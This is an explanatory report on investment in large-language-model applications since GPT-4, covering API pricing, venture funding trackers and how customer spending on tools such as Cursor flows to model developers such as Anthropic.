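# Investment in applications of large language models since GPT-4 and its effect on funding for AI capabilities research

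## From GPT-4 to a market for applications: the companies and the kinds of money

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, after training on a very large body of writing. Companies sell many products built on these models, including chatbots and coding assistants. Since March 2023, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, customers and investors have put very large sums into these products. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power and money behind AI. Some of the money put into these products pays for capabilities research, the work of making models more capable. However, customers' payments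 pass through several companies before they fund research, and these companies report their money in ways that are easy to confuse.

### GPT-4 and its API

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). The model took in text and images and returned text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes two stages of training. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token, a short word or part of one, in a document. It then adjusted the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of sample answers steer the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI kept the model's size and the computing power used to train it secret, for reasons of competition and safety.

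OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for the exam. Its staff were already using the same model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, and this breadth mattered more to people planning products than any single score.

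Outside companies reached the model through an API, an interface through which their software sends a request and gets a reply, and paid for each use. OpenAI had sold access to earlier models this way since June 2020. For GPT-4, it began with a waiting list and charged 3 cents per 1,000 tokens sent and 6 cents per 1,000 returned. A company whose coding tool sent 6,000 tokens of a customer's program and got 1,000 back therefore paid 24 cents. Microsoft offered GPT-4 through its own cloud service at the same prices, with billing from 1 April (*Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service*).

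OpenAI made GPT-4 generally available through its API on 6 July 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability*, 2023). From that day, every existing API customer with a record of successful payments could use the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, millions of developers had requested access since March. Any later increase in usage limits would depend on how much computing power the company could find.

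A company could now build a product by paying to use another company's model instead of training its own. It set the model's task and style by writing instructions in ordinary language, in what OpenAI calls a system message. It still had to design the product, choose which text to send with each request, and find customers. Using the model cost cents per request, whereas training one would have required paying for data, specialists and computing power before the first sale. But the company depended on a supplier for the quality and price of the main thing it sold.

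### From the customer to the chip maker

One example of this chain is Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, a San Francisco company founded in 2022. Bao (鲍) reports in *"AI编程新贵"Cursor来时路*, written for a Chinese financial news site, that Cursor launched in March 2023, the month GPT-4 was released. Its annual recurring revenue grew from $100 million in early 2025 to more than $2 billion a year later, according to Techzine's *SpaceX acquires Cursor for $60 billion*.

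Suppose a programmer asks Cursor to find out why a web page loads slowly. Cursor gathers the relevant code, adds its own instructions and sends the whole text to a model, for instance one of Anthropic's Claude models. The model runs on chips in a data centre and returns a correction, which appears in the programmer's editor. The payments go the same way as the request:

- The customer, here the programmer or an employer, pays Cursor, the application company.
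- Cursor pays Anthropic, the model developer, for the tokens it uses.
- Anthropic pays a cloud company such as Amazon for the use of its data centres.
- The cloud company pays for the chips, often to Nvidia, the largest designer of them.

These payments can be large. Bao reports that, according to an employee familiar with the numbers, Cursor's API use supplied about 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue in Cursor's early days. The figure comes from one unnamed person and covers an undated period when Anthropic was much smaller, so it is better as a sign of how much the two companies once depended on each other than as a measurement. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* reports that Anthropic in turn paid Amazon's cloud business $1.35 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025, citing a source with direct knowledge of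 the billing.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The chips are mainly Nvidia's, but Google also designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium.

Model developers also sell applications themselves. OpenAI has ChatGPT, and Anthropic has Claude Code, a coding assistant that competes directly with Cursor. According to Bao (鲍), Claude Code's annualised revenue had reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, about $500 million more than Cursor's at the time. ChatGPT subscribers pay OpenAI directly, and an investor who buys shares in OpenAI is paying for both a chatbot business and a research laboratory. "Investment in applications" therefore has no sharp boundary. The clearest cases are companies that sell a product built on someone else's model.

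Cursor is no longer one of the clearest cases. SpaceX, which had merged with the model developer xAI in February 2026, completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Cursor (2026) named access to SpaceX's chips for building stronger models as a main benefit of the deal. SpaceX also rents data centres to Anthropic, which now competes with Cursor, once its largest source of income.

Cloud companies resell models, and how much the developer earns from these sales depends on the contract. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI historically received 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, but has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026.

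### Five kinds of money

News reports about AI use at least five different quantities, all in billions of dollars and often in the same paragraph.

- Equity raised is what investors pay a company for new shares. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.
- Customer revenue is what a company earns from its customers over a stated period. Anthropic's was $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from its stock-market filing.
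- Run-rate revenue takes recent sales and scales them up to a year. Anthropic's was above $65 billion in July 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.
- Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).
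- Compute commitments are contracts to buy or rent computing power in future years. They make up most of the $895.4 billion of future spending that Nolan found in Anthropic's filing.

Added together, these examples come to about $1.7 trillion, a figure that measures nothing at all.

One reason is that they cover different periods. A run rate annualizes recent sales. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies a month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the two, according to an unnamed source cited in a Reuters Breakingviews passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Treating the result as a year's income badly overstates that income when a company is growing fast. During the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, by Epoch AI's figures, while its revenue for the quarter was $4.73 billion, according to Morningstar. The method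 is not dishonest, since a run rate of $65 billion in July implied about $16 billion a quarter, and the third quarter brought in $17 billion.

A company can raise equity and leave it in the bank. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion on hand. A funding round therefore shows how much a company can spend, but is a poor measure of how much research it has already paid for.

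Commitments are even further removed from actual spending. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate it would take more than twenty years to spend the $895 billion it has committed, so the contracts only make sense if spending keeps rising steeply. Some contracts are also less binding than others. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in all, but InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. At any moment, then, Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion. Its customers have committed to even less because they can leave whenever they like, a mismatch that Kahn (2026) identifies from the filing in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions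 in compute*.

The other reason is that the same dollar is counted several times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer pays Cursor $100, Cursor passes $60 of it to Anthropic, and Anthropic passes $30 of that to Amazon. Together the three companies report $190 in revenue, although the customer spent only $100. Investors' money can also be counted more than once. Bao reports that Cursor's gross margin was negative for a long time, meaning that the direct cost of serving its customers was more than they paid. Investors had to cover the difference, and that money counts once as equity raised by Cursor and again as revenue at its suppliers. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and is one of the main companies renting it computing power, so some of Amazon's money can come back to it as rent.

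Capex and commitments also overlap. Amazon's purchase of a chip is capex, and Amazon then recovers the price by renting the chip out, perhaps under a contract that Anthropic lists among its commitments. Not all capex is for language models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used roughly 20% to 30% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and even with the laboratories inside Google and Meta the share was probably under half. The rest ran other companies' models and other systems, such as those that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

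### Why research costs so much

Developers use computing power for training and inference. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. The developer pays for training before the first sale, and that cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model, whereas the cost of inference grows with every request. Much the same chips can do either job, so a developer has to divide its supply, and chips answering requests from Cursor's users are unavailable for experiments.

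Capabilities research includes much more than the final training run. Before GPT-4, OpenAI spent two years rebuilding its training software and designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud business. A year before GPT-4, it trained GPT-3.5 as a first test of the system, and found and fixed bugs. A run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings until one works, so the company also trained far smaller models by the same method. It extrapolated from models that used as little as one ten-thousandth of the computing power to predict GPT-4's final loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce. Each small run costs little compared with the large one, but a laboratory needs many of them, and people who know which ones are worth trying.

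Investors paid for most of the research at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on inference, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Epoch calls these numbers somewhat speculative because they come from press reports of the company's accounts. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.5 billion, so the amount left after paying for inference covered less than half of the research computing. The gap between revenue and research spending was wider at MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts in their listing documents. In the first half of 2025, for example, Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and had revenue of $27 million.

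The rest of the inquiry addresses three questions. How much money has gone into applications since GPT-4, counting each dollar only once? How does that money affect research: how much of it gets there, how much capability does it buy, and how much would investors have supplied anyway? Could the money run short? Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and developers now plan to spend far more on data centres than they earn. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* links nearly $50 billion of debt to that plan, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

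## How much has been invested in application companies

Venture capital, the money that investors pay for shares in young private companies, is the easiest part of AI funding to count, because companies usually announce funding rounds. Several organisations add up these announcements, and their totals for AI in 2025 range from $95 billion to $259 billion. Most of this money went to model developers, data-centre companies, chip designers and makers of robots and self-driving cars. Application companies that do not build frontier models probably raised about $12 billion on a narrow definition and about $30 billion on a loose one.

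Venture totals leave out what established companies spend on their own products, such as the assistant Microsoft added to its office software, and this spending may be large. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment in the European Union, including internal spending by companies and governments, could have reached €294 billion in 2023. That is about 2.4 times the venture capital that went to AI companies worldwide that year.

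### The yearly totals

The most consistent yearly series comes from PitchBook, a financial data company, and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), an American trade body. It covers only the United States, whose companies receive about three quarters of the world's AI venture capital, according to the OECD. The figures below come from PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), and the shares for 2022 to 2024 are calculated from its totals.

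| Period | US venture investment in AI | Share of all US venture investment | AI deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $84.1 billion | 36% | 5,220 |
| 2023 | $70.6 billion | 42% | 4,965 |
| 2024 | $115.8 billion | 54% | 5,840 |
| 2025 | $209.0 billion | 65% | 6,827 |
| January–June 2026 | $355.9 billion | 86% | 3,258 |

American startups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 82.7% of it went to AI companies, according to NVCA (2026). That is about $427 billion for AI, twice the total for 2025. Only about $70 billion of it came in the third quarter. A few very large rounds explain most of the difference between quarters.

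AI funding fell in 2023, the year GPT-4 was released, because venture investment was still shrinking after a boom in 2021. AI companies raised 16% less than in 2022, and all other American startups raised 37% less. Since then AI funding has multiplied, while funding for the other startups has stayed at roughly $100 billion a year. Some of that shift may be relabeling, since startups that would once have called themselves software companies now have good reason to call themselves AI companies.

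Crunchbase, a startup database, counted $65 billion of investment in AI companies worldwide in 2023 (TechBriefly, 2026). Its count rose to $114 billion in 2024 and $202.3 billion in 2025 (Claw Times, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, AI companies raised $102 billion of the $159 billion that Crunchbase counted for all startups (International Business Times, *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding*, 2026).

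The OECD's figures go back further and look quite different. They show AI companies raising $257.3 billion in 2021, $123.6 billion in 2023 and $258.7 billion in 2025. On this measure, AI funding since GPT-4 has only returned to about its level in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. GPT-4 was not released until 2023, so a large part of what the OECD counts as AI investment must be in something other than products built on it.

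### Why the trackers disagree

Five counts of investment in application companies in 2025 differ by a factor of nearly three. The S&P Global figure below comes from Winslow's *S&P: Funding for GenAI Applications Nearly Tripled in 2025*. The figure from CB Insights, a market research company, comes from AI Info Trend's *What the 2025 State of AI Report Reveals About Funding*.

| Tracker | AI funding in 2025 | What it counts |
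|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | over $95 billion | Generative AI "applications" worldwide, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not infrastructure |
| Crunchbase | $202.3 billion | AI startups of all kinds worldwide |
| PitchBook-NVCA | $209.0 billion | AI companies of all kinds in the United States |
| CB Insights | $225.8 billion | Equity funding of AI companies of all kinds worldwide |
| OECD | $258.7 billion | Venture capital for AI companies of all kinds worldwide, 61% of all venture capital |

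S&P's figure is the lowest because it covers only generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code). It also leaves out infrastructure, such as chips, cloud services and tools for handling data, for which S&P counts a further $35 billion. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) gives a total for all kinds of AI companies of over $200 billion, which is close to Crunchbase's figure.

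The other four disagree mainly about which companies to call AI companies. For the United States alone in 2025, PitchBook-NVCA count $209 billion, the OECD $194 billion and Crunchbase $166 billion. PitchBook applies the label broadly, including to Stripe, which processes payments, and Polymarket, where people bet on events. The OECD combines industry categories from Preqin, another data company, with an automated keyword search of companies' descriptions of themselves.

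The OECD's estimate that AI received 61% of all venture capital therefore depends partly on its method. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) gives a higher total for venture capital in 2025 than the OECD does, $469 billion against $427.1 billion, but a smaller amount for AI, which makes AI's share only 48%. Both organisations found a great deal of money going to AI, but its share is known much less exactly than the 61% figure suggests.

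Trackers also have to decide what counts as investment. At the start of 2026 xAI raised $20 billion, of which only $7.5 billion was equity, according to CB Insights (2026). The accounting firm KPMG included the full $20 billion in its list of venture rounds. Investors may also promise money in one year and pay it in another, so yearly totals depend on whether a tracker counts money when it is announced or when it is paid.

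Finally, the trackers revise their numbers. In mid-2025, CB Insights put its 2024 total at $104.7 billion (freewritings.law, 2025), and a few months later at $108.0 billion (Crowdfund Insider, *AI Funding on Track to Double 2024's Record Total of $108B*, 2025). Crunchbase first put AI's share of venture funding in the third quarter of 2025 at 46% (Reuters, *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows*, 2025), and a year later at 50%. Trackers often learn of small deals late, so the most recent quarter tends to look smaller and more concentrated in large deals than it will after a year of corrections.

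### When "applications" include OpenAI

S&P Global's series is the only one of the five with "applications" in its name, but it covers the developers of foundation models as well as the companies that build on them. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which companies can build other products. S&P divides generative AI into two layers, infrastructure and applications, and includes the creators of foundation models in the application layer. That layer therefore contains OpenAI and Anthropic along with their customers.

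In the first nine months of 2025, investors put $73.60 billion into generative AI application companies by S&P's definition, which includes foundation model providers (Struta, 2025). Without those providers, the total was $8.77 billion. The larger figure is therefore about eight times the investment in products built on other companies' models.

Fierce Network's *Applications in focus as GenAI funding growth skyrockets* (2025) reported that application companies received four times as much funding as infrastructure companies in the first half of 2025. It counted OpenAI as an application company, and a single $40 billion round for OpenAI made up most of the applications total.

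The second quarter of 2026 is an even clearer case. According to James (2026), in *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026*, generative AI application companies raised about $70 billion in 18 deals, and Anthropic's round accounted for $65 billion. The rest is simple arithmetic:

$70 billion − $65 billion = about $5 billion for the other 17 deals, or roughly $300 million each.

This $5 billion is an upper limit for application companies within S&P's count, because some of the 17 deals may have been for smaller model developers. It is also approximate, because it is the remainder of a total that James gives as a round number, $70 billion. An error of half a billion dollars in that total would change the remainder by a tenth.

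Anthropic's $65 billion round included $15 billion that investors had committed earlier, according to PitchBook-NVCA, so new commitments were $50 billion.

The same subtraction does not work for the first quarter. S&P's total for the first half of 2026 was $217.7 billion, which leaves about $148 billion for January to March. But *GenAI Foundation Model Funding Records and Data Center Power Debates* (Reynolds and Struta, 2026) lists rounds for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that add up to $170 billion. S&P must have left some of that money out of its quarterly total, perhaps because it was debt or because the companies had yet to receive it. These figures therefore can't be used to calculate how much other companies raised that quarter.

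### What companies without frontier models raised

S&P's narrower series, which excludes foundation model providers, is the best available starting point. In S&P's data, funding for application companies grew quickly, but funding for model developers grew much faster.

| Period | All generative AI "applications" | Without foundation model providers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $3.06 billion | – |
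| 2024 | $37.23 billion | $7.70 billion | 21% |
| January–September 2025 | $73.60 billion | $8.77 billion | 12% |
| April–June 2026 | about $70 billion | at most about $5 billion | at most 7% |

The only guide for 2022 is the OECD's estimate of $2.8 billion for generative AI as a whole, so application companies probably raised less than that. If they raised money at the same rate in the last quarter of 2025 as in the first three, their total for that year was about $11.7 billion. They raised $19.5 billion from January 2023 to September 2025, less than a third of what Anthropic raised in one round in spring 2026.

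This series probably understates investment. S&P found 143 rounds in 2025 for all generative AI applications, while PitchBook-NVCA counted 6,827 AI deals in the United States alone. Not all of those deals were for generative AI, but S&P must be missing many small rounds. The OECD put the median AI deal in 2025 at $5 million, and a few thousand deals of that size would total more than S&P's entire figure.

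S&P also puts some application companies in other categories. Struta gives a total of $110.17 billion for the entire AI industry in the first nine months of 2025. Subtracting $73.60 billion for generative AI applications and $27.47 billion for infrastructure leaves $9.1 billion. This seems to have gone to the other two groups on S&P's market map, which are older kinds of AI application and "agentic" AI (AI that takes actions for its user as well as producing text). Adding all of it to the narrower series gives $17.9 billion for the nine months, or about $24 billion a year.

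A report on 2025 by Crunchbase and HumanX, an AI conference company, gives a still looser estimate. It put total AI venture funding at about $210 billion. According to The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025* (2026), 15% of this, or about $32 billion, went to companies selling AI-driven software, 19% to infrastructure, and 11% to robotics and defence. TechBriefly reports that foundation-model companies received 40%. Health and security were the largest fields, and many products in both use kinds of AI unrelated to language models.

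Estimates for 2025 therefore range from about $12 billion to about $32 billion. CB Insights counted $93.1 billion in funding for developers of large language models, about three times the high estimate. Even if application companies had passed on every dollar they raised to model developers, the developers would still have received more directly from their own investors. Customers' spending on applications is a separate and larger stream of money, covered in the next section.

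The OECD's own figure for generative AI in 2025, $35.3 billion, is close to the top of the range, but this is probably a coincidence. The figure is less than OpenAI's $40 billion round, so it cannot include all the money that went to model developers. The OECD seems to have counted some of these developers in another category, possibly IT infrastructure and hosting, which totals $109.3 billion.

Some companies are hard to classify as either application companies or foundation labs. In July 2025, Struta (2025) listed Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, among the successful "wrappers", a mildly derogatory term for companies that build products around someone else's model. Seven months later, another S&P article called Perplexity a foundation lab. S&P's narrower series also includes Runway, which makes video production tools. A company can do a good deal of model research without being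 listed as a frontier developer.

#### Funding by sector

Coding and text applications attract the most capital, according to James, while funding for audio products such as those of ElevenLabs and Suno is growing fastest. Coding companies have raised some of the largest rounds of any application sector. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, raised $900 million in 2025 at a valuation of $9.9 billion, according to the OECD. That round equaled about a tenth of all the investment S&P counted for companies without foundation models in the first nine months of the year. Anysphere's valuation rose from $2.6 billion to $29.3 billion over 2025, but a valuation is a price for the whole company, and most of the increase was not money Anysphere could spend. SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor does not belong in these totals either, because the payment goes to the company's shareholders.

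Cognition, which makes coding agents, raised $400 million in the third quarter of 2025 at a valuation of $10.2 billion. According to PitchBook-NVCA, it was one of seven American companies that raised $1 billion or more in the second quarter of 2026, and by then it was valued at $26 billion. If S&P's total for that quarter includes Cognition's round, the company raised at least a fifth of the $5 billion that remains after subtracting Anthropic's round.

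Medicine is the only main application sector for which S&P's articles give a total. Healthcare AI companies raised more than $6.7 billion in 254 deals between the start of 2023 and September 2025, an average of about $26 million per deal. This total is not directly comparable with the $19.5 billion above, because it covers every kind of healthcare AI, including drug discovery. The closest example of a language-model product is Abridge, whose software works with conversations between doctors and patients. The company raised one of the larger application rounds of spring 2025. Struta describes the sector as fragmented, with no clear winner in the competition for funding. Hospitals are more eager to try AI for billing than for treating wounds or giving medicines.

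Only general descriptions are available for law and customer service. S&P says companies specializing in law, healthcare and coding still attract seed and early-stage money, and Struta places customer service among the strongest uses of AI agents. Any precise total for either sector would depend heavily on which companies it included.

### A few companies take most of the money

Four companies raised about 65% of the world's venture capital in the first quarter of 2026, according to Crunchbase figures in Digital Applied (2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion, xAI $20 billion and Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, $16 billion, according to KPMG figures in AltAssets' *AI megadeals helped global VC investment surge to record $330.9bn in Q1* (2026). KPMG counted more venture capital in total than Crunchbase did, so these four rounds made up 57% of its total. None of the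 four companies is an application company in the sense that Cursor was.

Funding was less concentrated in the second quarter. Ten deals accounted for $105 billion, or 46%, of the $227.4 billion that KPMG (2026) counted, and the other 8,430 deals made up the rest.

Rounds of $100 million or more made up 79% of AI funding in 2025 according to CB Insights, 77% according to Crunchbase and 73% according to the OECD. These figures are close even though the trackers define AI companies differently. By Crunchbase's count, the share was 67% in 2024, and only 233 companies raised rounds of this size in 2025.

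This concentration has not reduced the money going to smaller rounds. In the United States, deals below $100 million fell from 43.8% of all venture investment in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA. Applied to total investment in each period, these shares come to about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026, so the annual pace has barely changed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rounds seem to have added to ordinary venture investment rather than displaced it. Application companies raise most of their rounds in the ordinary venture market, and there is little sign that the developers' fundraising has left them short of money.

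By some counts, investors now divide their money among fewer deals. CB Insights found that the number of venture deals worldwide, in all industries, fell 17% in 2025, while the number of rounds of $100 million or more rose 77%. By July 2026 the quarterly count was at its lowest in a decade, according to another CB Insights report (2026). The number of AI deals in the last quarter of 2025 was also below 2024 levels, even though AI funding that quarter was a record $83.2 billion.

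PitchBook-NVCA's figures for American AI companies do not show the same fall. PitchBook-NVCA counted 17% more AI deals in 2025 than in 2024, and 3,258 in the first half of 2026, only slightly below the previous year's pace. An estimated 5,674 American startups of all kinds raised their first venture round in those six months, a pace that would make 2026 a record year. PitchBook probably picks up many small rounds that CB Insights does not, since CB Insights found only 2,772 AI deals worldwide in the first half of 2025. The fall in deal numbers is well established for venture capital in general but doubtful for young American AI companies.

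Companies that do raise money often raise a lot. Advika Jalan of the investment firm MMC Ventures told Struta that some companies with a team but no product would not raise less than $20 million. Such large rounds push up total funding without any increase in the number of companies, or necessarily in what they build.

In the third quarter of 2026, a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, together taking about a third of all venture funding, according to International Business Times. The largest rounds, $5 billion each, went to the data company Databricks and the model developer Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then filed to go public, and money raised in a public offering does not count as venture capital. Venture totals may therefore fall in the coming years even if investors give model developers more than ever.

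## How spending on applications reaches the companies that build models

When a customer pays for an AI application, part of the money goes to the company that built the underlying model. That company spends some of this on running the model, and only the rest can help pay for research. The rest has probably been 10 to 50 cents per dollar the customer spends. This amount depends mostly on whether the application company charges enough to cover its own costs.

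### Following one dollar

Suppose a programmer pays a coding company $1. The company spends 50 cents on tokens from a model developer and keeps 50 cents for its staff, offices and marketing. The developer spends 30 of its 50 cents on the computing power that answers the programmer's requests, and has 20 cents left. In general:

contribution to the developer = a × g

Here *a* is the share of the dollar that the application company spends on model use, and *g* is the developer's gross margin, the share of its revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. In the example *a* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.4, so the contribution is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or 20 cents. The developer doesn't necessarily spend those 20 cents on research, because it also has to pay for sales staff, lawyers and other expenses.

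The table shows the contribution from $1 of customer spending for other values.

| Spent on model use per dollar of revenue (a) | g = 0.2 | g = 0.4 | g = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 cents | 10 cents | 15 cents |
| 0.5 | 10 cents | 20 cents | 30 cents |
| 1.0 | 20 cents | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| 1.3 | 26 cents | 52 cents | 78 cents |

The last row describes an application company that sells below cost. It charges a customer $1 for a service that uses $1.30 of tokens, and its investors pay the other 30 cents. The developer therefore receives $1.30 per dollar of customer revenue, which is more than it would receive if the application company made a profit. A price war between application companies benefits the developer for as long as investors will fund the losses.

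The formula also works for a dollar invested in an application company, but *a* is then harder to know, because the company may spend the dollar on tokens, engineers or training its own model, or leave it in the bank. *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reports that Cursor had about $1 billion in cash in August 2025, and cites a source who put its monthly cash burn in single digits, presumably meaning millions of dollars. At that rate Cursor was using less than 1% of its cash each month, so most of its investors' money had not yet reached Anthropic or anyone else.

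### What the developer keeps

A value of 0.4 for *g* fits Anthropic's results for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $2.7 billion on inference that year and had $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies a gross margin of 40%. Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility* gives a margin of 33% for OpenAI.

Estimates for 2026 are higher. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Anthropic The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) put Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reported that Anthropic projected a rise from roughly 50% to 77% by 2028, though a company raising money has an incentive to make optimistic projections.

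PitchBook made its estimate before Anthropic's accounts were public, and a rough check against them suggests it was probably too low. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that studies private companies, reports that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times everything it spent on computing and infrastructure, research included, which puts that spending at 48% of revenue. Even if all of that computing had served customers, Anthropic's gross margin would have been about 52%, unless it had large direct costs other than computing.

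In the third quarter the ratio fell to 1.72, which lowers the minimum to about 42%. Anthropic blamed the fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. These ratios are averages across all its customers, and *g* may be lower on sales to a large buyer such as Cursor if it gets a discount.

### What Cursor paid for models

An application company's gross margin gives a fair estimate of *a*. If the margin is 25%, direct costs take 75 cents of each dollar of revenue, and for a company that builds on someone else's model, most of those costs are tokens. Dotan puts the usual gross margin for subscription software at 70% to 80%. An AI company with margins like that could spend at most 20 to 30 cents of each dollar of revenue on models.

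Coding companies have spent far more. Investors said in 2025 that AI coding editors were losing money because of what they paid model developers, according to TechCrunch's *Why Cursor's CEO believes OpenAI, Anthropic competition won't crush his startup*. Cursor's margins are better documented than any other application company's, but the figures come from unnamed sources and outside estimates.

Cursor made a small gross profit for at least its first year, according to sources quoted by the newsletter writer ethanding in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*. By August 2025 its gross margin was negative. Dotan traces the largest losses to individual programmers who paid a fixed subscription but used the product so heavily that Cursor paid Anthropic much more for their use than they paid Cursor. Business customers were more profitable because they paid partly by use.

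Tech Trenches cites an estimate by Foundamental, an investment firm, that in mid-2025 Cursor had annual revenue of $500 million and was paying Anthropic $650 million a year. That would make *a* equal to 1.3 and mean that Cursor was losing $12.5 million a month before paying salaries, which is hard to reconcile with a cash burn in the single-digit millions. The estimate is probably somewhat high, unless customers' advance payments made up the difference.

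Price changes by Anthropic also affected Cursor. Where's Your Ed At reported that Cursor's monthly bill from Amazon's cloud business rose from $6.2 million to $12.6 million in June 2025. Anthropic had just introduced service tiers that raised the price of prompt caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed. Coding tools depend heavily on caching because they send much of the same program with every request. Cursor was also growing quickly, so the price change may not explain all of the increase, and the bill covers only what Cursor paid Amazon.

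Cursor responded in July 2025 by switching to usage-based pricing and passing model developers' API fees on to its customers, according to TechCrunch. Its $20 monthly plan now includes $20 of model use at API prices plus a bonus, and its $60 plan includes $70, according to Amplifying's *Cursor*. A customer who uses the whole allowance on the larger plan gets about $1.17 of tokens, at list prices, for each dollar paid. Cursor makes money on these plans only if it pays less than list price or if enough customers leave part of their allowance unused.

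The new prices did not end the losses. Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026 and turned positive only that spring, according to The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin*. Its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion in November, so its revenue for the quarter was at least $250 million. Investors were therefore covering a gross loss of at least $57 million.

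The true cost of models may have been higher still. The Information reports that some startups, including Cursor, record part of their inference spending as marketing, which improves their gross margin without changing their total losses.

By April 2026 Cursor was making a slight gross profit. Sacra attributes this to Cursor's in-house Composer models and to Cursor sending more requests to cheaper models. In the table below, the third column is based on the assumption that all of Cursor's direct costs were payments for model use, and the fourth on the assumption that model developers had a gross margin of 40%.

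| Period | Cursor's gross margin | Model cost per dollar of revenue | Left for developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year or more | slightly positive | just under $1.00 | just under 40 cents | ethanding |
| Mid-2025 | −30% (outside estimate) | $1.30 | 52 cents | Tech Trenches |
| Quarter to January 2026 | −23% | $1.23 | 49 cents | The Information |
| April 2026 | slightly positive | under $1.00 | under 40 cents | Sacra |

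The April 2026 figure is the least certain. When Cursor answers a request with its own model, Composer, it pays for chips but buys no tokens from Anthropic or OpenAI. A growing part of its direct costs therefore did not go to outside model developers.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is likely to take this further. The all-stock deal made Cursor's maker a wholly owned subsidiary (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*), so Cursor can now get models from its parent company. Cursor also expects the models it builds at SpaceX to be "more economical to run" (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). Cursor's customers may still choose Claude, but SpaceX now has a reason to steer them to other models.

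### How much of Anthropic's revenue came from coding customers

In the summer of 2025, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, were together paying Anthropic about $1.2 billion a year, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins*. The article puts this at nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, which fits the $5 billion run rate Anthropic had reached by August. But the article also ties the $1.2 billion to the $4 billion run rate from earlier in the year, and it was 30% of that.

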